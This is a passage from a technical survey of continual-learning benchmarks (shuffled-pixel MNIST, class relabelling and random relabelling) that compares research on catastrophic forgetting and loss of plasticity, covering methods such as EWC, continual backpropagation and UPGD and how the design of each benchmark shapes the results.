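Convolutional layers lose their usual advantage on Permuted MNIST. They apply the same small filter at every position of an image, which works because neighbouring pixels are related and the same edge or curve can appear anywhere. Shuffling separates neighbouring pixels, so most studies use fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel.

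A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so all the tasks are equally hard for a fresh network of any width. The initial first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution, so any reordering of them is as likely as the original. If the weights are reordered to match the pixel shuffle, training on the shuffled images produces the same outputs at every step as training on the original images from the original weights. A fresh network's accuracy, averaged over random starts, is therefore the same for every shuffle. Accuracy on task 1 can serve as the fresh-network baseline for the whole sequence, without training a new network on each later task.

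### A test of forgetting

*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) used just two tasks, each with a different pixel order. It compared the problem to learning Italian after Spanish, where the words differ but much of the grammar carries over. Ideally, a network that had learned to detect pen strokes and combine them into digits would connect the new pixels to its existing stroke detectors.

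They trained networks with two hidden layers and one of four activation functions, which turn a unit's weighted sum into its output. They trained each type of network with and without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units for each training example, and tried 25 random settings for each of the eight combinations. Dropout improved joint performance on both tasks for every activation function, and the networks largely succeeded at classifying both pixel orders.

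They do not seem to have done so by reusing stroke detectors. The first-layer weights of the best network showed no visible change when the task switched, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the higher layers had adapted to a nearly arbitrary projection of the new pixels. Their way of choosing the network may have favoured this result. They stopped training when the combined error on both tasks no longer improved, and inspected the network with the lowest combined error. A network whose first-layer weights had changed substantially would probably have forgotten the old task and so would not have been selected.

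The ranking of activation functions changed a great deal when Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the experiment with two categories of Amazon product reviews, and with reviews paired with digits. The network that performed best on shuffled digits therefore could not be relied on to do well on other pairs of tasks.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used shuffled digits to test a remedy for forgetting, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters for that task. During task B it adds a penalty for moving the important weights:

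$$\text{total loss}=L_B+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w_i$ is a weight, $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance $F_i$, called the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to a label. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

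Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three shuffles in sequence, with 20 passes through the data for each. With ordinary gradient descent, accuracy on the first shuffle dropped as soon as training on the second began, and dropped further with the third. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected accuracy on the first shuffle much better, but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned each new shuffle and kept high accuracy on the old ones.

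They then compared EWC with dropout on longer sequences. To get the best results from dropout, they tried 50 combinations of settings and stopped training on a task when the error over all shuffles so far began to rise. Average accuracy with dropout still fell as tasks accumulated, while the error with EWC grew only modestly. Earlier methods had worked reasonably well on at most two shuffles.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also measured which weights two tasks shared in a network with six hidden layers. When they shuffled only a central square of 8 × 8 pixels, the tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the square was 26 × 26 pixels, or 86% of the image, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output. Shuffling pixels allows roughly this split in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something different,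 but they inspected the appearance of first-layer weights in a network without EWC, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

Researchers still use shuffled digits to test forgetting. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication that shares the original paper's title, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) extends the sequence to 200 shuffles and measures average accuracy on the last five. Ordinary gradient descent forgot severely even across those five. A version of EWC that keeps a running estimate of the importance of weights stayed competitive with the paper's own method, but only because it received a signal each time the task changed. A version without that signal also forgot severely.

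### Why a good score can mislead

By 2018 almost every proposed method did well on Permuted MNIST. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, saw this as a weakness of the test, which they called an "unrealistic best case scenario". New situations usually resemble old ones closely enough to cause confusion, as when a 7 looks like a 1, but a shuffled digit looks like nothing the network has seen. They compare shuffling the pixels to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover, whereas a real rover would only drive onto different ground.

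They argued that this favours methods such as EWC, which penalise moving weights away from their old values. The error signal at output $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, the predicted probability minus the correct value of 0 or 1, so it is largest for confident mistakes. When a new task resembles the old one, the network makes confident mistakes, and the resulting large gradients overwhelm the penalty early in training. On shuffled digits the network is less certain, so the gradients are smaller and the penalty still constrains the weights.

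To check this, Farquhar and Gal compared shuffling the pixels with splitting the digits, so that the network learned 0–4 and then 5–9. Early in the second task, the average entropy of the network's predictions was 0.453 for shuffled digits and 0.003 for the split, where lower entropy means more confidence. Gradients in the output layer were also much larger for the split.

However, the comparison is confounded because the split changes the labels as well as the images. After training only on 0–4, a network gives almost no probability to 5–9, so training on each new example lowers the probabilities of the old labels and raises that of a new one. With shuffled digits, the network has already trained on all ten labels, and the effects of different examples partly cancel. Some of the difference in gradients may therefore come from the new classes. The balance between gradient and penalty can't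 explain everything either. Farquhar and Gal made the penalty 10, 100 and 1,000 times stronger on split digits without a significant improvement, and they inferred that the penalty also pulls the weights in a wrong direction.

The practical part of their criticism does not depend on the explanation, because the ranking of methods changes between benchmarks. On shuffled digits, variational continual learning, a method related to EWC, did well without storing any old images, and storing images without using its penalty did worse. When the digits came in five successive pairs, with one output layer for all ten, variational continual learning and EWC classified only the latest pair correctly, and nearly all of the benefit came from stored images.

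In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the failure on split digits. After training on all five pairs, EWC reached 19.8% accuracy and ordinary gradient descent 19.5%, about what a network would score if it classified only the last two digits correctly. A simple method that stored about 1,100 old images and mixed them into each training batch reached 90.8%.

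Hsu and colleagues used shuffled digits to compare EWC with Adagrad, an optimiser that takes smaller steps for weights that have already received large gradients. An online version of EWC was significantly better than Adagrad only in the class-incremental scenario, one of the three that van de Ven and colleagues distinguish, and both methods performed poorly there. In this scenario, every digit in a new pixel order counts as a new class, so ten shuffles make 100 classes. Adagrad and the other simple methods generally scored at least as well on shuffled digits as on split ones, even though the shuffled version had more tasks and classes.

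Hsu and colleagues attribute the benchmark's limits to the very low correlation between inputs from different shuffles, which fits the small pixel overlap estimated earlier. With such low correlation, the tasks have few low-level features that a model could share between them or confuse. A method that works on shuffled digits may therefore still fail on tasks that resemble one another.

The same independence is useful for testing plasticity, where interference between similar tasks would complicate the result. Every shuffle has the same classes, number of images and difficulty, and the number of possible tasks is practically unlimited. Small networks are enough, so researchers can repeat an experiment under many conditions.

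### Eight hundred shuffles in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) relied on these advantages in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Their main experiments used natural photographs, and they used shuffled digits to test how general the loss of plasticity was. The paper appeared in *Nature* after a preprint titled *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

Their version, Online Permuted MNIST, has 800 tasks. In each task, the network sees 60,000 images one at a time, each only once, and updates its weights after every image. It gets no signal when the shuffle changes. The standard network has three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The score for a task is the network's average online accuracy on that task.

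Accuracy first rose from task to task and then fell steadily through the rest of the sequence. Dohare and colleagues varied three conditions:

- **Step size.** The decline occurred at every step size they report, although the step size affected the shape of the curve.
- **Width.** With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer and 150 tasks, the smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some.
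- **Speed of change.** They changed the shuffle every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million examples and always trained on 48 million in total, which gave 4,800, 480 or 48 tasks. Accuracy fell across tasks even at the slowest rate.

Each task has a million examples, so the network trains on each image about 17 times on average. The decline is therefore not just a result of switching tasks before the network has had time to learn.

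Three changes inside the network accompanied the decline. The weights grew steadily. More hidden units died, meaning that they output zero for all of 2,000 sampled images at the start of a task. At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The effective rank of the layers' outputs also fell. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the sum of all singular values of a layer's output matrix, then

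$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. It would be 2,000 for a layer whose 2,000 units all contributed equally and independently, and close to 1 for a layer whose units were near-copies of each other.

Dohare and colleagues note that on this benchmark a dead unit in the first layer stays dead, because pixel values are never negative. A rough calculation shows when this holds. Shuffling does not change an image's total brightness, which is $784\times0.1307\approx102$ for an average digit. Across random shuffles, a unit's weighted sum therefore averages 102 times its mean weight, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{784}\times0.3081\,\sigma\approx8.6\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its weights.

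Suppose the mean weight is $-0.5\,\sigma$ and the bias is zero. The weighted sum then averages $-51\,\sigma$, six standard deviations below zero, and practically no shuffle will make it positive. A dead unit receives no gradient, so its weights never recover. A unit whose weights average close to zero could in principle become active again when a new shuffle moves bright pixels onto its positive weights. Subtracting the mean from every pixel would remove the effect of total brightness, so whether dead units stay dead depends on preprocessing as well as on the shift.

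The three internal changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Networks with dropout lost more plasticity than ordinary ones, even though their number of dead units, weights and effective rank were similar. With Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the share of dead units rose early to about 60% and accuracy fell severely.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the decline, and adding small random changes to the weights as well almost eliminated it. Continual backpropagation, which gives fresh starting weights to a few little-used units during training, prevented the decline altogether. It also did better than resetting the whole network for each task, so the network must have kept something useful from earlier shuffles, as the early rise in accuracy also indicates. The later layers could plausibly store what it kept, because their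 weights remain usable in principle, but the experiment did not test which layers were responsible.

### What ten tasks cannot show

Farquhar and Gal describe the usual forgetting benchmark as a sequence of ten shuffles. Over so few tasks, the standard network of Dohare and colleagues might appear to be getting better at learning, since its accuracy rises at first. Damage inside the network would also be hard to see. If 25% of the 6,000 units in its three hidden layers die at an even rate over 800 tasks, only about 19 are dead after ten. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter little when a network learns only a few tasks.

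With two shuffles, Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout was best both for learning the second and for remembering the first. Over 800 shuffles, Dohare and colleagues found that more dropout made performance decline faster and more sharply. The two studies also differ in how often the network saw the data. Goodfellow and colleagues passed through it many times, which lets a network overfit, while Dohare and colleagues passed through it once. Dropout is mainly a defence against overfitting, so it helps much less in a single pass.

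Hsu and colleagues found that penalties for changing old weights became less effective as task sequences grew longer, and questioned whether such methods solve forgetting. Long plasticity runs don't test forgetting, because the network is scored only on the current shuffle. Continual backpropagation measures a unit's usefulness only on current data, so it does not protect old tasks.

### Resetting weights and keeping recent examples

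*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) compares resetting individual weights with resetting whole units. Continual backpropagation and a similar method, ReDo, reset whole units. On MNIST, resetting one first-layer unit discards 784 incoming weights at once. The new method resets an individual weight when the product of the weight and its gradient is small, which indicates that removing the weight would hardly change the loss.

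The test used 1,000 shuffles, with one pass through each in batches of 30 images. The networks had three hidden layers of either 100 or 10 units, with or without layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a common mean and spread. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each condition. In the network with 100 units per layer and no normalisation, resetting weights and resetting units both kept accuracy stable. With 10 units per layer, the methods that reset units lost accuracy after the first few tasks, and they lost more with normalisation. Resetting weights kept accuracy stable in all four networks. This worked when the new weights were drawn at random from the starting distribution, but setting them to zero did not preserve plasticity.

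Permuted MNIST is an easy test for resetting weights, because the old first-layer weights are in the wrong order after a change of task and replacing them destroys little that the network still needs. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs, adding five new classes at a time until there were 100 while continuing to train on the old ones. Existing features remain useful in that setting. Resetting weights reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it, and the network still performed worse in the end than one trained from scratch.

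In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) gave a small Transformer 100 recent labelled images along with the image to classify. They reduced the images to 49 pixels and trained on 7,000 shuffles. Averaged over 20 runs, the Transformer's test accuracy on the current task rose as tasks went by, while the accuracy of an ordinary network with three layers of 2,000 units fell. The Transformer had about 70,000 weights and the ordinary network about 8 million.

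The memory in this experiment supplies examples of the current task, whereas experience replay usually rehearses old tasks to prevent forgetting. Each batch contained 400 images and the memory kept the last 100, so after the first batch of a new task, every stored image came from the current shuffle and can serve as a worked example of the new pixel order. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Transformer learned a general procedure for learning from such examples without changing its weights. Permuted MNIST suits this procedure unusually well because all 7,000 tasks are the same problem apart from the order of the pixels.

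The experiment does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of the architecture. Wang and colleagues did not run the ordinary network with a memory on shuffled digits, because training on such long inputs was too slow. In their simpler regression task, an ordinary network with the same kind of memory learned nothing useful. They also did not compare the Transformer with resets or other remedies.

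The plasticity studies also differ widely in how much training their task counts represent:

| Study | Shuffles | Weight updates per shuffle | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | 800 | 60,000 | 48 million |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,000 | 150 | 1.05 million |

Wang and colleagues used the most tasks but the fewest updates, about as many as Dohare and colleagues used for 18 tasks. The ordinary network of Wang and colleagues still lost accuracy, but they trained it with a variant of Adam, and Adam caused the most severe loss of plasticity in the 800-task experiment. The decline therefore cannot be attributed to the number of shuffles alone. Differences in the number of updates may explain why L2 regularisation kept accuracy mostly flat for Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues but only slowed the decline for Dohare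 and colleagues, although their networks also differed in width.

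## Class relabelling: the same images with the class names exchanged

Class relabelling puts a network's last-layer weights in the wrong order, as a pixel shuffle does to its first-layer weights. Because images of one class still share a label, the network could keep every feature it has learned and change only which output stands for which class. Ordinary training disturbs the features anyway, so class relabelling is useful for testing whether a network can preserve features that are still useful.

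### Reordering the output layer

Write $h(x)$ for the features that the last hidden layer computes from image $x$. The output layer gives class $k$ the score

$$z_k(x)=v_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$$

where $v_k$ is one row of output weights and $b_k$ is a constant. Suppose a new task renames class $k$ as $\sigma(k)$. If each row and its constant move to the new name, so that $v'_{\sigma(k)}=v_k$ and $b'_{\sigma(k)}=b_k$, every image gets the same scores as before under the new names. Accuracy on the new task then equals accuracy on the old one, including on unseen images.

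For example, a network might classify cats, dogs and trucks using a last hidden layer with three units, which respond to fur, whiskers and wheels. A cat image produces the features (2, 2, 0). In the second task, cats get the label "truck", dogs get "cat" and trucks get "dog".

| Output | Weights after task 1 | Score for the cat image | Weights that solve task 2 | Score for the cat image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
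| "cat" | (1, 1, −1) | 4 | (2, −1, −1) | 2 |
| "dog" | (2, −1, −1) | 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | −4 |
| "truck" | (−1, −1, 1) | −4 | (1, 1, −1) | 4 |

The three rows have only changed places. In a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 150 units and 47 classes, the output layer holds about 2.5% of the weights, and the other 97.5% could stay the same. A learner given the information that only the names had changed would need about one example of each class.

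### Why gradient descent disturbs the features

Gradient descent has no operation for exchanging rows, just as it has none for reordering pixels. After task 1, the network in the example gives the cat image a probability of 0.88 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and almost zero for "truck". The correct answer is now "truck", so the errors at the three outputs are 0.88, 0.12 and −1.00. Backpropagation multiplies these errors by the current output weights, which are still those of task 1, to find how the loss depends on each feature:

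$$\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,v_k=(2.12,\ 1.76,\ -2.00)$$

Before the relabelling, the same calculation gave (0.12, −0.24, 0.00). The error signal that reaches the hidden layers is now about 13 times as large. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it makes the earlier layers respond less to fur and whiskers in a picture of a cat, even though the new task needs those responses.

The output layer learns at the same time, but gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on this image moves the first weight in the "truck" row from −1 to −0.8, but its value in the reordered solution is 1. Until the rows have changed enough, training on more cat images propagates similar errors into the earlier layers. Freezing those layers would prevent the damage, but the learner would need a signal that only the names had changed.

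*On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* shows how slowly a network can recover from one relabelling. Lillo and Cheney trained residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then copied the trained networks, permuted the class names once and trained all the weights for another 2,400 steps of 256 images each, or about 12 passes through the training set. They compared an ordinary network with one pruned to half of its editable units and one that started with few active units and grew to half as well.

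When only the final classifier had been pruned or grown, the grown network reached about 25% accuracy 500 steps after the relabelling, compared with 19% for the ordinary network and 16% for the pruned one. All three finished near 51%. Before the relabelling, the grown network had an accuracy of 61.2% and the pruned network 61.9%. Reordering the output weights to match the new class names would have preserved these accuracies from the first step.

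A linear classifier trained on the frozen features reached 55.1% accuracy for the ordinary network and 57.0% for the grown one. Exchanging the class names doesn't change how well such a classifier can do. The features therefore already contained enough information to exceed the 51% reached by retraining every weight, although the two methods may have used different amounts of training.

The result also depended on where the network was edited. When Lillo and Cheney grew or pruned units in all the convolutional stages, the final accuracies were 41.9% for the grown network, 46.2% for the pruned one and 51.3% for the ordinary one. Linear classifiers on their original features had ranked them in the same order, at 45.4%, 50.5% and 55.1%. The grown network's average accuracy over the 2,400 steps also fell as the edits covered more stages, from 36.5% when only the classifier was edited to 28.4%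 when all stages were. Editing more stages also leaves a smaller network, so location is not the only difference. A single relabelling measures how fast a network adapts, but not whether it adapts more slowly over many tasks.

### Opposite rankings on shuffled pixels and exchanged names

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested remedies for both problems over long sequences of tasks. Their networks receive one example at a time, predict its label, learn from it and discard it, with no signal when the task changes. Each run has one million examples. To shift the inputs, they shuffled the pixels of MNIST every 5,000 examples. To shift the concept, they exchanged the class names every 2,500 examples in CIFAR-10, EMNIST (47 classes of digits and letters) and mini-ImageNet (100 classes of photographs).

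Some of the remedies protect old weights. S-EWC, a streaming version of EWC, pulls each weight toward a running average of its past values, so it needs no task boundaries. Other remedies only maintain plasticity, such as shrink and perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds noise to them and worked well for Dohare and colleagues.

Elsayed and Mahmood's own method, utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD), tries to do both. It updates each weight $w$ by

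$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\xi\right)(1-\bar U)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\xi$ is random noise and $\bar U$ is the weight's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility is the amount by which the loss would rise if the weight were zero, which they approximate as $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$. Useful weights therefore change less, and less useful ones receive more of both the gradient and the noise.

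The method only partly protects useful weights. It divides each utility by the largest one in the network and passes the result through a sigmoid function, so the most useful weight still receives 27% of its full update and a weight of zero utility receives 50%. The method also averages utility over time, which matters just after a relabelling. Removing a weight that supports a confident wrong answer would then lower the loss, so a good feature would look harmful if the method used only its current utility.

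Their plasticity metric measures how much one update improves the prediction on the example it has just used:

$$p=\max\left(1-\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}},\,0\right)$$

A loss that falls from 2.0 to 1.5 gives a plasticity of 0.25. They average $p$ over windows of two tasks each and define loss of plasticity as the first average minus the last, counting from the middle of the run. For forgetting, they subtract the online accuracy in the last window from that in the first window of the run:

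$$\text{forgetting}=A_1-A_T$$

This assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that features from one task remain relevant to the next. A network that keeps its features should then improve from task to task, and a positive value means it has become worse.

The formula for forgetting measures the same fall in online accuracy that other studies report as loss of plasticity. A falling curve therefore counts as loss of plasticity when pixels are shuffled and as forgetting when class names are exchanged, and the interpretation depends on the argument about what a network could have reused. If an experimenter reset all the weights before every task, accuracy would neither rise nor fall, so the network would score zero for forgetting even though it had kept nothing.

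| Dataset and change | Tasks | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 200 | Fully connected, 300 and 150 hidden units | Shrink and perturb and UPGD kept their accuracy, S-EWC declined |
| CIFAR-10, exchanged names | 400 | Convolutional | Methods against forgetting kept improving, while methods without protection reached little more than 40% |
| EMNIST, exchanged names | 400 | Fully connected, 300 and 150 hidden units | UPGD and most methods against forgetting kept improving, the others declined |
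| Mini-ImageNet, exchanged names | 400 | Two trainable layers on a frozen ResNet-50 | Methods against forgetting did best, shrink and perturb stayed at a lower level |

The ranking reverses between the two kinds of shift, which is consistent with how the tasks differ. S-EWC pulls first-layer weights toward their old values. Those values suit an old pixel order, so they fit poorly after a pixel shuffle, but they remain useful when only the class names are exchanged.

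There were exceptions. The performance of S-RWalk, a streaming version of a method designed for both problems, declined on shuffled pixels. S-RWalk performed adequately on relabelled CIFAR-10 but poorly on EMNIST. S-SI, another method that protects important weights, also performed poorly on EMNIST. UPGD was among the best methods on all four benchmarks.

The comparison between MNIST and EMNIST is the most informative because both networks have the same hidden layers, though the images, number of classes and task length still differ. Mini-ImageNet is a much weaker test of whether a network can preserve its features. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of mini-ImageNet's images, and its weights were frozen, so forgetting could occur only in the two layers above it.

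### Whether the benchmarks separate the two problems

Elsayed and Mahmood chose shuffled pixels because they expected each shuffle to make the old features irrelevant, leaving loss of plasticity as the only problem. To support this, they report that accuracy and their plasticity metric correlate strongly across methods.

Results in *NeuMoSync* suggest that old weights are still useful after a shuffle. The paper compared networks trained on earlier shuffles with fresh ones over 50 pixel shuffles of MNIST. Across the five methods tested, the experienced networks' average advantage in accuracy over the measurement period ranged from 5.6 to 17.7 percentage points. If something useful carries over between shuffles, a network can also forget it, so shuffled pixels do not completely isolate loss of plasticity. The advantage need not come from features, however. The fresh networks of two methods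 averaged only 12% accuracy, close to chance, so part of the advantage may come from weights whose size is better suited to learning.

On relabelled CIFAR-10, the same comparison gave an advantage of only 0.3 to 8.9 points, and four of the five methods transferred less than they did on shuffled pixels. The datasets and the amount of training differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two shifts. The CIFAR-10 results still show that a network may gain little from earlier tasks even when, as here, it could in principle reuse all its features.

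Most methods lost no plasticity on relabelled CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but most did on EMNIST, which has 47. Elsayed and Mahmood also suggest that having only ten classes makes the change milder, because each class has a 10% chance of keeping its name. That chance is about 2% with 47 classes and 1% with 100. But the share of classes that change names then rises only from 90% to 98% and 99%, which is a small difference to explain why most methods lost plasticity on one dataset and not the other. A task of 2,500 examples also has about 250 per class in CIFAR-10, 53 in EMNIST and 25 in mini-ImageNet, and the networks differ too.

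Later results contradict the claim in both directions. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units lost plasticity over 100 relabellings of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. *NeuMoSync* trained a much larger ResNet-18 on relabelled mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and none of the methods it compared showed explicit plasticity loss. The paper attributes this to the network's high capacity.

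Training length doesn't explain the whole pattern either. The small network of Razavi Rohani and colleagues processed 100,000 examples per task, in 20 passes through 5,000 images, compared with 2,500 in Elsayed and Mahmood's CIFAR-10 tasks. But the ResNet-18 processed about 160,000 per task, in four passes through some 40,000 images, without an obvious decline. The number of classes alone therefore doesn't determine whether relabelling causes plasticity loss, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show what does.

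The small network did not lose plasticity across 400 pixel shuffles, although Dohare and colleagues found a clear decline across 800. Its training took 250,000 weight updates, compared with 48 million in theirs. It did lose plasticity on the CIFAR-10 relabellings, where training took 625,000 updates. The type of shift may have contributed to the difference between shuffles and relabellings, but so may the 20 repetitions of each image.

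### What counts as forgetting

Accuracy on the old labels is a poor measure of forgetting here, because perfect adaptation to the new labels reduces it to chance. In *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent*, an earlier paper on the same method, Elsayed and Mahmood (2023) instead define forgetting as the loss of learned features. They favour Hetherington and Seidenberg's measure, relearning time, because a system that learns continually never stops for a separate test.

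A network may relearn slowly because it has lost its features or because it has lost its ability to learn. Elsayed and Mahmood acknowledge that these two causes are hard to separate, because it is unclear how to build a network that never loses plasticity. Even networks with only linear units lost plasticity in their experiments.

After 100 relabellings of CIFAR-10, *NeuMoSync* tests relearning by briefly training copies of the final network on each earlier task, with its old labels, and comparing their accuracy with that of fresh networks. ReDo, which resets inactive units, had an average advantage of 10.4 points on these old tasks but only 1.4 on tasks it had not seen. For continual backpropagation, both figures were below 0.4. Old labels can thus leave a trace that an accuracy test without retraining would miss. Some of ReDo's larger advantage on old tasks may come from extra training,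 since the final network had trained on more tasks than most of the networks in the test on new ones.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, propose a definition that does not refer to tasks or correct labels. Let a learner predict labels, draw labels at random from its own predictions and train on them. These labels contain nothing that the learner did not already expect, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the learner has lost information. Sanati and colleagues measure this "propensity to forget" as

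$$\Gamma_k(t)=D\big(q\,\|\,q_k^*\big)$$

where $q$ describes the learner's predictions before the extra training at time $t$, $q_k^*$ is their average after $k$ steps of it, and $D$ measures the difference between the two.

Under the definition, a learner can change its predictions without forgetting. For example, a learner that recognises cats might give a 90% probability to the old names, under which a cat is a "cat", and 10% to new names, under which it is a "truck". One labelled cat is enough to show which names are in use. If the label is "truck", the probability of the old names falls to zero, and so does the learner's accuracy on old labels for cats. But the average probability of the old names after the update, weighted by the probability the learner gave each label, is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$, the same as before. Sanati and colleagues prove that learners that apply the rules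 of probability exactly, as this one does, never forget in their sense.

Neural networks forgot in all the deep learning experiments, even when the data distribution stayed fixed. In a small problem where new classes arrived, the propensity to forget rose sharply when the task changed. The networks trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, so some forgetting can help.

A network can count as having forgotten under one of these definitions but not another. If it reordered its output layer after the class names were exchanged, it would fail on the old labels but keep all its features. Sanati and colleagues would not count the failure itself as forgetting either, since it could be a justified change of belief. But their measure does not show whether lost information would have helped with the next task, which is what Elsayed and Mahmood want to know. Testing this requires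 a later task that can use the old features, as class relabelling does.

### Class names and random labels on CIFAR-10

With random relabelling, reordering the output layer no longer solves the next task. *NeuMoSync* applied both kinds of relabelling to CIFAR-10 for 100 tasks each, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It reports these average final accuracies:

| Method | Class relabelling | Random relabelling |
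|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | 90.1% | 38.2% |
| CReLU, which outputs the positive and negative parts of each unit | 89.4% | 35.0% |
| ReDo | 77.4% | 27.1% |
| EWC with a pull toward the initial weights | 69.7% | 25.1% |
| The paper's own method | 92.8% | 64.7% |

Random labels are harder even for a fresh network, so the gap does not measure loss of plasticity. Early in a task, freshly initialised networks averaged 31 to 37% accuracy with class relabelling and 11 to 12% with random labels. The amount of training also differed, with 20 passes through 5,000 images for each class relabelling and 50 passes through 1,200 images for each random labelling.

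The paper also reports results for MAML, a method that first learns good starting weights from many similar tasks. The network returned to these weights at the start of every task, so it could not lose plasticity from one task to the next. It reached 92.4% with class relabelling and 21.6% with random labels. Good starting weights can supply features that separate the classes, but when labels are random the network must still learn the label of each image individually.

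Razavi Rohani and colleagues tested a network of the same size on the same two kinds of task. The plain ReLU network lost plasticity on both, and severely with random labels. Their remedy, which in a ReLU network gives each unit a learnable slope for negative inputs, maintained plasticity on both. L2 regularisation did not maintain plasticity well even with class relabelling.

Class relabelling also made it possible to test accuracy on unseen images. A network with purely linear units lost generalizability but not trainability, because its test accuracy fell from task to task while it kept its training accuracy.

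The severe decline with random labels is harder to attribute to the labels. Razavi Rohani and colleagues trained for 700 passes on each random-label task, which took 52,500 weight updates, compared with 6,250 updates for each class relabelling. Memorising labels for so long may have damaged the network as much as their lack of structure did. Separating these explanations would require training on the same images for the same number of passes with both kinds of label.

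## Random relabelling: memorising new labels for the same images

Random relabelling, the harsher form of concept shift, gives every image its own random label for each task. Liu and Mou call it the most studied setting in research on loss of plasticity. Researchers have used it to find several ways in which training damages a network, but some remedies that work on it fail when labels keep their structure.

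### What the network has to change

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) follows Kumar and colleagues in using 1,200 images and 400 passes per task. With a batch size of 16, each of the 50 tasks takes 30,000 weight updates. In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) use 2,048 images, and also a harder version with 16,384 photographs and 1,000 possible labels.

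Keeping a network's features and permuting its final layer solves a relabelling task only when whole classes exchange names. Kastner and colleagues write that a network can solve random-label tasks this way, but of the $10^{1200}$ ways to label 1,200 images with ten classes, at most $10!$, or about 3.6 million, are renamings of the previous labels. Specifying a renaming takes about 22 bits, compared with $1200\times\log_2 10\approx3{,}986$ bits for random labels.

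If the last hidden layer has at least 1,200 units and the images' feature vectors are linearly independent, the network can fit any labelling by changing only its output weights. A layer of 100 units is almost never enough, so the hidden layers have to change as well.

Successful training on one task can make the next task harder. A network that has memorised the labels tends to produce similar features for images with the same label. With ten labels, about 120 of the 1,200 images share each label, and the next task splits those 120 into ten groups of about 12. The network then has to separate images that it has just learned to treat alike. If whole classes exchange labels instead, images that shared a label still share one, so the network can keep the same grouping.

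Random labels have no pattern that generalises to new images, so the benchmark measures only trainability. Random labellings are equally hard on average for a fresh network, so accuracy on the first task can serve as the baseline for later tasks, as it can with pixel shuffles.

Some learning can still carry over, because the images stay the same. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that early layers align with the main directions in which the images vary, which can speed up later training. Later layers specialise, and their ReLU units can become inactive. Kastner and colleagues found that resetting the network before every task worked poorly on relabelled CIFAR-10, because each task was too short for the network to memorise the labels from scratch. A method that kept most of what the weights had learned did much better.

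### Probing plasticity with random targets

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define plasticity as the ability to change predictions in response to many possible learning signals. To measure it, they copy a network's weights $\theta$, train the copy on a randomly chosen probe task and record the final loss:

$$\text{plasticity}(\theta)=b-\text{average final loss over probe tasks}$$

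The constant $b$ is the loss of a trivial predictor. It cancels when they compare the same network at two points in training. The probe tasks ask for a number for each input $x$, which they generate with a second, randomly initialised network $f$:

$$g(x)=a+\sin\big(10^5 f(x)\big)$$

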